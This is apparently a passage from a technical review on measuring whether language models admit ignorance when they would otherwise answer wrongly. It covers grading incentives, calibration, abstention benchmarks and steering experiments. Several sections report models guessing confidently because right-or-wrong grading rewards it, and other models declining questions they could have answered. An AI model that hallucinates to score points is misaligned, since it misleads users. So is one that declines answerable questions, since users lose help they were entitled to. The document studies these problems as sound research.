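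Birthdays are their standard case, because nothing about a person reveals the date. Suppose the training text answers 99.9% of birthday questions, as in type B, and the model has never seen this person's birthday. It minimizes its training loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 0.001 and spreading the remaining 0.999 evenly over 365 dates. The cut-off for the validity test is one divided by the number of wrong dates, which is 1/364, or about 0.00275. Each date has a probability of about 0.00274 and "I don't know" has 0.001, so the model classifies every reply as invalid. It is wrong about the valid half of the test and right about the other half, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. With two valid replies, 364 wrong dates and a $\delta$ of zero, the bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 99.6%. Although the model is calibrated and its training text contained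 no errors, it says "I don't know" only once in a thousand attempts.

For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, not counting replies of "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

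A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would a system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues use such cases to argue that hallucinations aren't inevitable. But pretraining trains a model only to predict text, and both systems would poorly predict text in which people usually answer.

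### Phrases that follow the conventions of the text

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence that base models learn to use "I don't know" from the writers of their training text. The researchers trained a base model with 318 million parameters on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, then gave it descriptions of 92 real and 92 invented historical events. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, averaged 74.7 for the invented events and 31.3 for the real ones, so the model's probabilities partly distinguished real history from fiction.

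The researchers then sampled replies to questions and counted expressions of uncertainty, such as the Chinese for "do not know" and "have not heard". These appeared in 8.3% of replies to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of replies to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a courtesy in the old texts, where an official says "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed answer. On their account, the model learned both the phrase and the settings in which officials used it.

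A similar test covered seven other small base models. Four English GPT-2 models used words such as "I don't know", "not sure" and "perhaps" in about 4% of replies, whether the question was familiar or unfamiliar. Three Japanese models, trained largely on Wikipedia and web text, almost never used such words. GPT-2 XL, the largest of the eight at 1.56 billion parameters, continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with 6.6 billion people.

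These results fit the author-ignorance argument, but they don't test whether "I don't know" tracks errors, because the researchers never scored the models' answers as right or wrong. Counting "perhaps" also mixes hedged answers with admissions of ignorance. The English test used 30 questions and the Japanese test ten. The difference in Classical Chinese comes from seven snapshots of one training run, so Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. GPT-2 XL expressed uncertainty more often on unfamiliar questions (4.7% against 2.7%), but a gap of that size could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that saying "I don't know" doesn't emerge from language modelling alone, but results from models this small are limited support for such a broad claim.

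*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) found a related pattern in larger, mostly post-trained models. It traced their statements of confidence to influential training examples, which were sometimes texts that expressed confidence but weren't about the subject of the question, so post-training evidently doesn't stop models from imitating how unrelated texts express confidence.

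### Questions that are hard for people and models alike

The best reply to the author-ignorance argument is that authors and models are often ignorant of the same things. Few people know an obscure fact, so few write it down, and a model has little chance to learn it. If people also say "I don't know" more often about obscure facts, a base model that copies them will decline to answer many questions it would otherwise get wrong.

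Kalai and colleagues' definition can make this precise, although they don't use it for this purpose. Suppose a question appears $n$ times in the training text, and each reply independently gives the answer with probability $\alpha$. The chance that the model never sees the answer is

$$(1 - \alpha)^n$$

If a question appears three times, the chance that it never appears with an answer is 0.8% if authors answer 80% of the time and 51% if they answer 20% of the time. The model is therefore most likely to have missed the answers to the questions that authors decline most often. So "I don't know" should track errors to some extent even if the model has no information about itself.

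But $n$ varies widely between questions and can easily matter more than $\alpha$. A popular forum question might appear 50 times, and even if 20% of the replies admit ignorance, the training data will almost certainly include the answer. A detail that belongs on a reference page may appear once or never, but the model will still predict a confident answer because that is what reference pages contain. The two types of question in the example could arise this way.

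People who don't know an answer tend not to write anything, so much of the ignorance about obscure facts is missing from the training text. The text contains mainly replies from people who knew the answer or thought they did. Facts that nobody knows, such as the birth dates of many medieval figures, are an exception. Reference works do mark these as "unknown", so a base model could learn to decline those questions appropriately.

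Models also fail at some things that people find easy. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it replied 2 or 3, although the answer is 1. They attribute such errors partly to the model receiving words as tokens, which are chunks of text, rather than as separate letters. Few people would say "I don't know" to that question, so imitating them does not teach a model to say it. The same goes for popular misconceptions, which people state confidently and models repeat.

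Examples in the prompt could strengthen whatever tracking comes from shared difficulty, because they change which kind of author the model is imitating:

$$P(\text{IDK} \mid q, \text{examples}) = \sum_a P(a \mid q, \text{examples})\,P(\text{IDK} \mid q, a)$$

Suppose 5% of authors are candid and say "I don't know" to half of all obscure questions and 1% of easy ones. The other 95% say it to 1% of obscure questions and 0.1% of easy ones. Without examples in the prompt, the model outputs "I don't know" for 3.5% of obscure questions and 0.1% of easy ones. If the prompt includes one obscure question answered with "I don't know", the probability that the author is candid rises from 5% to 72% by Bayes' rule. The model then outputs "I don't know" for about 37% of obscure questions but only 0.8% of easy ones.

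The gap has grown from about 3 percentage points to 36, although the model has learned nothing about its own errors. If the model gets the obscure questions wrong, its "I don't know" answers now track its errors much more usefully. The calculation assumes that the model infers the author as well as Bayes' rule would. Real models may not, and in Kadavath and colleagues' tests, base models still chose "none of the above" too rarely even after 20 examples. Examples that attach "I don't know" to arbitrary questions would instead suggest an author who says it at random.

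### Separating shared difficulty from self-knowledge

Tracking errors through shared difficulty still counts, and it helps users just as much on the questions where it works. But it can't help on questions where a model's knowledge differs from that of people or other models. Tracking errors on those questions requires self-knowledge, meaning information about what that particular model will get right.

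Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Researchers can use the same comparison to test whether "I don't know" reflects self-knowledge. If it reflects only general difficulty, both models should say it about equally often on these questions, whichever model gets them wrong. If it reflects self-knowledge, each model should be more likely to say it on the questions it gets wrong.

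Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) show in *Masked by Consensus* why the choice of questions matters. They tested instruction-tuned models of similar size from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For each question, they recorded a model's internal activity before it answered and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether the answer would be correct. They then tried to predict the same model's correctness from another model's internal activity. On the full sets of questions, the other model's activity usually worked about as well.

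On about 80% of the factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong, so a probe could predict one model's correctness well by detecting only whether the other would succeed. When the researchers looked only at questions where the models differed, a model's own activity predicted its correctness on factual questions about 5% better than the other model's activity did, but it gave no advantage in maths. This suggests modest self-knowledge about facts. The probes detected it in internal activity, so it needn't affect whether a model says "I don't know".

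*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) is more sceptical that models have special knowledge of their own correctness. It trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were correct, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. A stronger model may just be better at checking answers, so the researchers also ran the test without showing the answers. They concluded that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. But they didn't focus on questions where the models differed, so the tests could have missed some self-knowledge in the way Ashuach and colleagues describe.

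For base models, the closest evidence comes from a second experiment by Kadavath and colleagues with models A and B, which they had pretrained on different data. They trained each model to predict A's success on trivia questions, and separately to predict B's. If a model has useful information about itself, it should predict its own success better than the other model does. When predicting B's success, B reached an AUROC of 0.872 and A reached 0.846. When predicting A's success, both reached 0.863. The experiment therefore found some sign of self-knowledge in B but none in A, and both models needed extra training to produce a score.

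With more than two models, a researcher can compare each one with the average of the rest. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which studies whether models can predict their own behaviour, estimates how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.72 and $c$ is 0.90, the share is 36%. The study didn't apply this to right and wrong answers, but the same calculation could give an upper limit on how much of a base model's error pattern self-knowledge could explain. The limit would depend on which other models are in the comparison.

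### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Post-training could in principle make a model say "I don't know" more consistently on the questions it would get wrong, because it doesn't have to reward imitation. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* predicts that reinforcement learning will push in this direction, since a model that is consistently overconfident or underconfident will get less reward. Whether it does depends on how wrong answers affect the reward.

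Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. On a type B question from the earlier example, a guess has a 10% chance of being correct, so it earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best reply under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", but under its rubric an admission of ignorance might still score below a reply with invented details.

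The title of the 2026 version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, summarizes this argument. The proof is about the best strategy for a test-taker who wants points. It can't show how strongly benchmark scores shape a given model, because that depends on how the model's developers use them.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target $t$. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected score for answering is

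$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Answering a type A question therefore earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, and answering a type B question earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6. The best strategy is to answer every type A question and decline every type B question, but the base model in the example made 200 of its 201 admissions on type A.

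## Scoring admissions against the answers the model is made to give

To score a model's admissions of ignorance, a researcher records which questions it declines and compares them with its forced answers.

### Choosing questions that have answers

Many abstention benchmarks, including *AbstentionBench*, rely on questions that nobody could answer as asked, for example because they leave out a necessary detail or assume something false. Declining these is useful, but whether a model should decline doesn't depend on what it knows, because any definite answer would be wrong.

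Adding unanswerable questions to a test can make a model's admissions seem to track its errors, even if it declines answerable questions at random. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 answerable questions wrong when forced to answer. When allowed to decline, it declines 100 of them at random, including about 40 it would have got wrong. The researcher adds 200 unanswerable questions, and the model declines 150 of them because they sound odd. It would now have got about 190 of the 250 declined questions wrong (76%), compared with about 410 of the other 950 (43%).

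In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether one signal could serve both purposes. Wagner gave five instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, questions from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes factual questions with ones that have no definite answer. The models' confidence, taken from their token probabilities, was clearly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but about the same for wrong answers as for answers to unanswerable questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first gap was 1.03 standard deviations and the second was 0.14.

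Wagner then trained simple classifiers on the confidence values. They predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but predicted whether a question was answerable with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. A classifier given only the question's words reached 0.87 on answerability, because SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and use different vocabulary. A model could therefore do well on SelfAware by declining questions that sound philosophical.

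The study's second benchmark, CREPE, avoids most of this problem because all its questions come from one Reddit forum and some happen to rest on a false assumption. On CREPE, the word-based classifier's score fell to 0.59, and the confidence-based classifiers' scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the questions that had one and 57% of those that didn't.

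Results from mixed benchmarks are also hard to compare. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) tested five existing methods for deciding when a model should abstain. The methods' average scores were about 14 to 20 percentage points lower on datasets that included unanswerable questions than on answerable datasets in the same broad domain.

The questions should also be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. If it gets 99% of them wrong, almost any question it declines will be one it would have gotten wrong, so the test can't distinguish good choices from random ones.

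### The scoring table

The researcher runs the questions once with a chance to decline and once without. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) saves time by repeating only the questions that the model refused and using the first-run answers for the rest. The two groups of answers then come from different prompts, so if the second prompt itself lowers accuracy, the refused questions will look harder than they are. Forcing an answer to every question in the second run is safer because all the scored answers come from the same prompt.

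Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly when it has to answer all of them. When it is allowed to say "I don't know", it says so on 100 questions, including 45 that it got right when forced to answer.

| | Forced answer wrong | Forced answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Answered | 345 | 555 | 900 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

When made to answer the questions it declined, the model gets 55% wrong, compared with 38.3% of the questions it chose to answer, so it is more likely to say "I don't know" when it would be wrong. But it declined only 55 of the 400 questions it would get wrong, or 13.75%. Its accuracy on the 900 questions it chose to answer is 61.7% (555/900), only slightly better than the 60% it would have had if it had answered every question.

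Comparing this result with other ways of choosing 100 questions helps show whether it is good. Suppose the researcher ranks the forced answers by the probability the model assigned them and counts the 100 lowest as declined, and 25 of those are right.

| Questions declined | Error rate among them | Share of all errors caught | Accuracy on the other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 40% | 10% | 60% |
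| The model's own admissions | 55% | 13.75% | 61.7% |
| The 100 least confident answers | 75% | 18.75% | 63.9% |
| 100 wrong answers | 100% | 25% | 66.7% |

The model's admissions identify its errors better than chance, but much worse than its probabilities could. This comparison is the most useful one for a base model because it measures separately how well the model's probabilities and its words identify its errors. The 55% alone doesn't show that difference.

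As the last row shows, 100 admissions catch only a quarter of the 400 errors even when the model would have answered all 100 of those questions wrong. A low share of errors caught may therefore just mean that the model rarely declines.

Rare admissions also make the result less certain. If the model had chosen the 100 questions it declined at random, they would have included 55 or more that it gets wrong roughly one time in a thousand. If it had declined only 20 questions and would have got 11 wrong, the rate would still be 55%, but random choice would do at least that well about one time in eight. Testing a base model that seldom says "I don't know" therefore requires a very large set of questions.

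Some papers combine the four cells into one score. Gourabathina and colleagues use abstain accuracy, which counts a decision as correct if the model declined a question it would have got wrong or answered one correctly:

$$\text{abstain accuracy} = \frac{\text{declined and wrong} + \text{answered and right}}{\text{all questions}}$$

In the example, abstain accuracy is (55 + 555)/1,000 = 61%. The same model would score 60% if it never declined. Declining improves the score only when more than half of the declined answers would have been wrong. If only 45 of the 100 had been wrong, the score would have dropped to 59%, even though 45% is still above the overall error rate of 40%. Abstain accuracy measures whether declining was worthwhile if a wrong answer and an unnecessary "I don't know" are equally bad. Declining can therefore lower the score even when a model is more likely to decline the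 questions it would get wrong.

Accuracy on answered questions has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise it by declining many questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark on Arctic science, found that ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy of eight models on the questions it answered, at 54%, but also declined 63% of the questions that had a valid option.

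Models that decline at very different rates are the hardest to compare. As a model declines more, it runs out of questions it would probably get wrong and starts to decline ones it would have got right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained versions of a model with different penalties for wrong answers. The version with a penalty of 10 declined about a third of a set of maths problems, and a version trained without a penalty got 75.2% of those declined problems right. The low error rate among the declined problems doesn't by itself show that the heavily penalised version was worse at recognising its errors, since it also declined more problems.

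*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* tries to remove this dependence with a Refusal Index. It assumes that each question has some probability of being refused and some probability of a wrong answer, and estimates the rank correlation between the two. Since the researcher sees only whether each event happened, the method assumes a joint distribution called a Gaussian copula:

$$C(u,v) = \Phi_{\rho}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(u),\, \Phi^{-1}(v)\bigr)$$

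Here $u$ and $v$ are a question's ranks for refusal and error, on a scale from 0 to 1. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rank to a value on a normal curve, and $\Phi_\rho$ is the joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The method finds the $\rho$ that fits the observed table. This gives one number for each model, even when refusal rates differ, but its accuracy depends on how well the assumed distribution fits. Comparing the models at equal coverage avoids that assumption but requires a way to make each model decline more or less often.

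### Ways of making a model answer

The simplest way to make a model answer is to remove the option to decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first asked questions with four numbered answers and later added a fifth option for abstaining (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*). Park, Cho and Lee (2026) deleted the sentence that told the model to reply "unknown" if it couldn't find the answer (*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*). With a base model, a researcher could use a prompt in which every solved example has a definite answer. The model can still write "I don't know" in reply to an open question, so removing the option works best with a fixed list of answers.

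Another method is to forbid abstention in the prompt, as Moon did with twelve post-trained models. This depends on the model following instructions, which base models have not learned to do reliably. The instruction may also change how a model answers, not just whether it does.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, blocked the tokens that begin an abstention. Their model marked abstentions with a fixed prefix, so they could change the scores of those tokens during decoding without changing the prompt. Blocking abstentions is harder in free text because a base model might begin both "I don't know" and "I think it was Paris" with "I", so blocking that token would also remove some real answers. If the researcher blocks only the full phrase, the model may write "nobody knows" instead.

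When the options are lettered, the researcher can avoid a second run by ignoring the probability of "Unknown" and taking the most probable of the other letters. This keeps the prompt the same, although including "Unknown" as an option may affect how the model ranks the others.

*Honesty over Accuracy* instead took the missing answers from a related model, the version trained without a penalty, by having it answer the problems that the other versions had declined. On the maths set, it correctly answered a third of the problems that the penalty-1 version had declined. The penalty-1 version might not have solved the same problems, because training may have changed what each version could solve. For the same reason, a base model's answers are a poor substitute for the forced answers of the assistant built from it.

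### Errors in the forced answers

A model may give different answers to the same question under two prompts. Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the option that a model chose when it couldn't abstain still had the highest probability among the four answers once it could. For GPT-4o, this was true of 82% of questions. The other three models changed more often on the questions they declined:

| Model | Same top answer, questions answered | Same top answer, questions declined |
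|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 91.7% | 67.4% |
| Qwen 80B | 90.4% | 76.7% |

Forced answers are therefore least stable on the questions where the scoring depends on them most. Researchers can reduce this problem by forcing several answers to each question, varying the wording or the order of the options, and averaging the accuracy.

Lucky guesses are a separate problem, because they make some correct admissions look wrong. On a question with two options, a model that knows nothing is right half the time. Even if its admissions were perfectly chosen, only about 50% of the answers it was then made to give would be wrong. With four equally plausible options, 75% would be wrong. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* puts chance accuracy at 12.5%, because it assumes that only half of the questions include the correct answer among their four options (½ × ¼).

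The options in a multiple-choice question are often not equally plausible. One of Kumaran and colleagues' questions asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and offers Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". A model that has never heard of the award can rule out "Golden Gate", which is not a person, and Pauling, who died in 1994. It can then guess between the other two and be right half the time. If it declines the question and then gets it right when forced to answer, the table counts its admission as unnecessary, even though it didn't know the answer. Open questions mostly avoid this problem because they give the model no options to rule out.

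Grading errors can also make a model's admissions seem to track its mistakes when they don't. Suppose the model in the worked example had declined its 100 questions at random, and 60 of its forced answers were right. If those answers were wordier than usual and the grader wrongly rejected a quarter of the correct ones, only 45 would count as right, and the error rate among declined questions would appear to be 55%, as in the worked example. If the grader instead rejected the same share of correct answers on all questions, any real difference in error rate between declined and answered questions would look slightly smaller.

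Exact match, which accepts an answer only if it has the same wording as a reference answer, is especially prone to this. On the Natural Questions dataset, Park and colleagues found that a search system called S3, running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 7.3% by exact match and 64.5% when another language model judged the answers. The grader can also misjudge whether a reply declined to answer. *AbstentionBench* labelled 300 replies by hand as full, partial or no abstention, and had to settle some of the labels by discussion.

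### Two checks on models trained to decline

Agarwal and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a post-trained coding model that they had trained further with reinforcement learning. The model could write a program or abstain, and a second model looked for bugs in its programs. After training, it abstained often, so they blocked abstention to see whether it would have failed the tasks it had declined.

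When the model was made to write a program for every task, its programs failed on 86% of the validation tasks it had declined and 58% of all validation tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the figures were 99% and 85%. The second difference looks smaller only because the model failed most of these problems anyway. It solved 15% of all of them but only 1% of those it had declined. Lucky guesses are unlikely because a program has to pass the benchmark's tests. The main weakness is that the result comes from a single training run.

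Park and colleagues tested two post-trained models that they had trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions from retrieved documents. The training prompt told each model to reply "unknown" if it couldn't find the answer in the documents. The table gives average accuracy over seven question sets.

| Model | Accuracy on questions it answered | Forced accuracy on questions it declined |
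|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 47.7% | 12.9% |

The researchers scored these answers by exact match, which probably missed some correct ones. On the same seven sets, using a model as the judge instead raised Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, far less than the 43-point difference between answered and declined questions. Accuracy on the forced answers was highest on 2WikiMultihopQA, at 20.7% for Qwen3-8B. Some questions in that set require choosing between two named things, so guessing may explain some of the correct answers.

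In both checks, the models' abstentions closely tracked the questions they got wrong when made to answer. But these models had been rewarded in training for abstaining on the right questions, so neither result shows what a base model does. Park and colleagues' models also learned to judge whether a set of documents contained an answer, which is easier than judging whether they remember a fact.

### Confidence and the decision to decline

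Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence predicts which questions it declines, and whether changing that confidence changes whether it declines. They used four post-trained models, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, and did not train them to decline. They left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4% of questions.

The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult factual dataset, and rewrote them with four options. Each model first had to choose one of the four. The researchers recorded the probability of its choice and used 1,000 other questions to adjust the temperature so that the probabilities matched its accuracy. They then added option 5 and told the model to choose it if no answer was clearly correct. They also warned the model that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Choosing option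 5 is therefore closer to "none of these is clearly right" than to "I don't know".

GPT-4o got 63.7% of questions right when it had to answer. With option 5 available, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 69.1%.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of declining from the model's earlier confidence $c$. For GPT-4o, with confidence as the only predictor, their coefficients give

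$$P(\text{decline}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.75 - 4.87c)}}$$

The model declines about 58% of the time at a confidence of 0.5 and about 16% of the time at 0.9. With these coefficients, it is equally likely to decline or answer at a confidence of about 0.56. The paper gives 0.77, from a version of the fit that also includes question difficulty.

Confidence predicted whether GPT-4o would decline to answer much better than the alternatives did. The researchers measured a question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly in 20 runs with the options shuffled. They also measured how well related Wikipedia text matched the question, and used a numerical summary of the question's wording to capture its topic and style. When all these factors were in one statistical model, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any other. Even so, confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106,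 where 1 would be a perfect fit, which left much of GPT-4o's behaviour unexplained.

Confidence also predicted declining to answer in the other three models. For DeepSeek and Qwen, GPT-4o's difficulty scores no longer predicted declining once the model's own confidence was included. This is some evidence that these two models weren't just declining questions that other models find hard. For Gemma, the difficulty scores still predicted declining.

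To test causation, the researchers used activation steering, which means they changed Gemma's internal activity while it read a question. They took 25 questions where Gemma strongly preferred its chosen answer to abstaining and 25 where it only slightly preferred its answer. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. They used the difference in average activity between the two groups as a direction for "more confident", then added it to or subtracted it from Gemma's activity on 500 other questions.

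Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. It declined 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. A further analysis attributed 67% of the effect to shifts in probability between the four answers and option 5, and 26% to a change in how readily the model declined at a given confidence.

This shows that the researchers found a direction that controls how often the model declines, but it is weaker evidence that confidence in the answer controls it. They chose the 50 questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of option 5, so the direction may partly encode a preference for or against option 5. Pushing along it would then change how often the model declines even if its confidence in the answers stayed the same.

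In the last experiment, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more as the threshold rose, and its confidence and the threshold had similarly strong effects on whether it declined. But it declined much more often than instructed. According to the fitted model, when its confidence was 80%, it would decline half the time at a threshold of only 46%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, which needed a reworded one.

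These experiments are good evidence that confidence helps determine which questions post-trained models decline. But the paper doesn't report forced accuracy on the declined questions, which would show whether the models decline the ones they would get wrong. For GPT-4o, we can estimate this from the totals. It got 637 questions right when forced to answer, and declined 566 when allowed to. If its answers otherwise stayed the same in both runs, it would have gotten 337 of the declined questions right.

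| GPT-4o, estimated | Forced answer wrong | Forced answer right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined (566) | 229 | 337 | 40.5% |
| Answered (434) | 134 | 300 | 30.9% |

On this estimate, GPT-4o was more likely to abstain on questions it would have gotten wrong, but about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right. The 57% of questions it declined included 63% of its errors, only slightly more than the 57% expected if it had declined at random. The true figures could differ, because its top answer changed on 18% of questions and some of the correct forced answers were probably lucky guesses.

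The steering results support the same conclusion. Switching from the strongest low-confidence steering to the strongest high-confidence steering raised Gemma's coverage from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If it still gave the same answers to the questions it had answered under low-confidence steering, it got about 51% of the additional questions right, compared with 59% of the original ones.

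Part of the reason is that confidence was an imperfect guide to correctness. The paper's supplement reports an AUROC for confidence of 0.63 to 0.75 on the test questions across the four models, though for GPT-4o the main text gives 0.90 and the supplement 0.746. The models also relied on a less accurate signal. The researchers showed each model its own earlier answer and had it rate how likely the answer was to be correct, using one of ten phrases from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60, yet they helped predict declining in all four models even after the researchers accounted for the token probabilities.

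Gemma's internal activity just before it answered contained more information about whether it would decline than either measure of confidence did. Among questions with similar confidence on both measures, this activity still predicted which ones the model would decline, with an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers could not identify the extra information, and they found no sign that it concerned whether the answer was correct.

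## Getting a model to admit ignorance and recognising when it has

Kumaran and colleagues could tell their post-trained models when to choose a fifth option, but whether a base model writes "I don't know" depends largely on what kind of text the prompt resembles. The researcher then has to decide which replies count as admitting ignorance, and that decision can change the result as much as the prompt does.

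### Prompts for a model with no user

The simplest prompt is the question alone. It doesn't suggest admitting ignorance, so any admissions reflect tendencies the model already has. But the model may continue with more questions instead of replying, so a low count of admissions may only mean that it seldom replied.

A transcript with one line for the question and one for the answer mostly solves this without mentioning "I don't know". The base-model prompt in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) also introduces a user who asks and an assistant who solves, and says the assistant should respond "I don't know" if the question is unanswerable or lacks information. This prompt supplies the reply and ties it to faulty questions, so it is a poor test of whether the model declines sound questions it would get wrong. Recent pretraining data may also contain chatbot conversations,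 in which case a base model playing "the Assistant" could be copying the habits of post-trained models.

Worked examples can show a model the reply "I don't know" as well as the answer format. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, compared bare questions, instructions and worked examples on GPT-3 base models, and examples helped the largest one most. But the researcher chooses which examples end in "I don't know", and a model may copy that pattern. If all the declined examples concern obscure people, the model can learn from the prompt to decline questions about obscure people. One check is to run a second prompt that keeps the same example questions and the same number of "I don't know" replies, but attaches those replies to different questions. If the model's admissions then stop matching the questions it would get wrong, the first set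 of examples probably produced the match.

Listing "Unknown" as an answer makes replies easy to count and lets the researcher read its probability directly, but models sometimes choose it just because it is there. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to true-or-false questions and found that three models chose it 34.5% of the time, while their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with unrelated words had a similar effect on these questions. Adding "Unknown" to questions with four lettered answers changed little.

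The option's label matters too. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) offered six post-trained models an option that read "I Don't Know/None of the above". Half of their questions had no correct answer among the other options, so a model could choose this one either because it didn't know the answer or because it knew the others were wrong. How often models choose the option also depends on the instructions. On questions about Carnatic music, GPT-4 Turbo chose it 20.3% of the time when the prompt only listed it and 34.0% when the prompt also encouraged abstaining.

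### Sampling a rare phrase, or calculating its probability

Without a prompt that encourages it, a base model may say "I don't know" very rarely. If the phrase has probability $p$ in each reply, the chance that it never appears in $n$ samples is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A researcher needs about $3/p$ samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a phrase with probability $p$ at least once. That is 300 samples for a phrase with a probability of 1% and 3,000 for one with 0.1%. Chen and colleagues drew 30 to 50 samples per prompt from their small base models. Even with 50 samples, a phrase with a probability of 1% would not appear about 61% of the time. Pooling many prompts gives a fair estimate of how often a model uses the phrase overall, but little information about which questions elicit it.

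*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about behaviour that only a few inputs trigger: when it is much rarer than one in $n$, $n$ samples nearly always give an estimate of zero, whatever the true probability. For one phrase after one question, there is an easy way out. The network already gives a probability for each token, so the researcher can multiply them:

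$$P(\text{IDK} \mid q) = p(\text{I} \mid q)\; p(\text{don't} \mid q, \text{I})\; p(\text{know} \mid q, \text{I don't})$$

If the three values are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, the phrase has a probability of 0.002. No sampling is needed, and the researcher can fill in the scoring table with expected counts. The expected error rate among declined questions is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}} p_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

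where $p_i$ is the probability of the phrase on question $i$, and the upper sum covers only questions with wrong forced answers.

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right when forced to answer, and gives "I don't know" an average probability of 0.002 on those and 0.006 on the other 400. Sampling one reply per question would produce about 3.6 admissions, 1.2 on the questions it gets right and 2.4 on the questions it gets wrong. Two thirds of the expected admissions therefore fall on questions the model gets wrong, which make up only 40% of the total, but four admissions are too few to establish that difference. Collecting 100 admissions would take about 28 samples per question.

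The calculation covers only the wordings the researcher thinks of, so it misses replies such as "no idea" and "nobody remembers". It also counts replies that go on to answer, such as "I don't know, but I think it was Paris". Even if the probabilities rank the questions well, they may be so small that a user would never see an admission, although later training could build on the ranking.

### One added line and a stated threshold

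Post-trained models can be told when to abstain, but the instruction may change how often they abstain more than which questions they abstain on. *AbstentionBench* found that a system prompt asking for "I don't know" on unanswerable questions raised abstention without significantly reducing responses to questions that should be answered. *Dr. No* (2026) found that an abstention prompt also made vision-language models decline more questions they could have answered.

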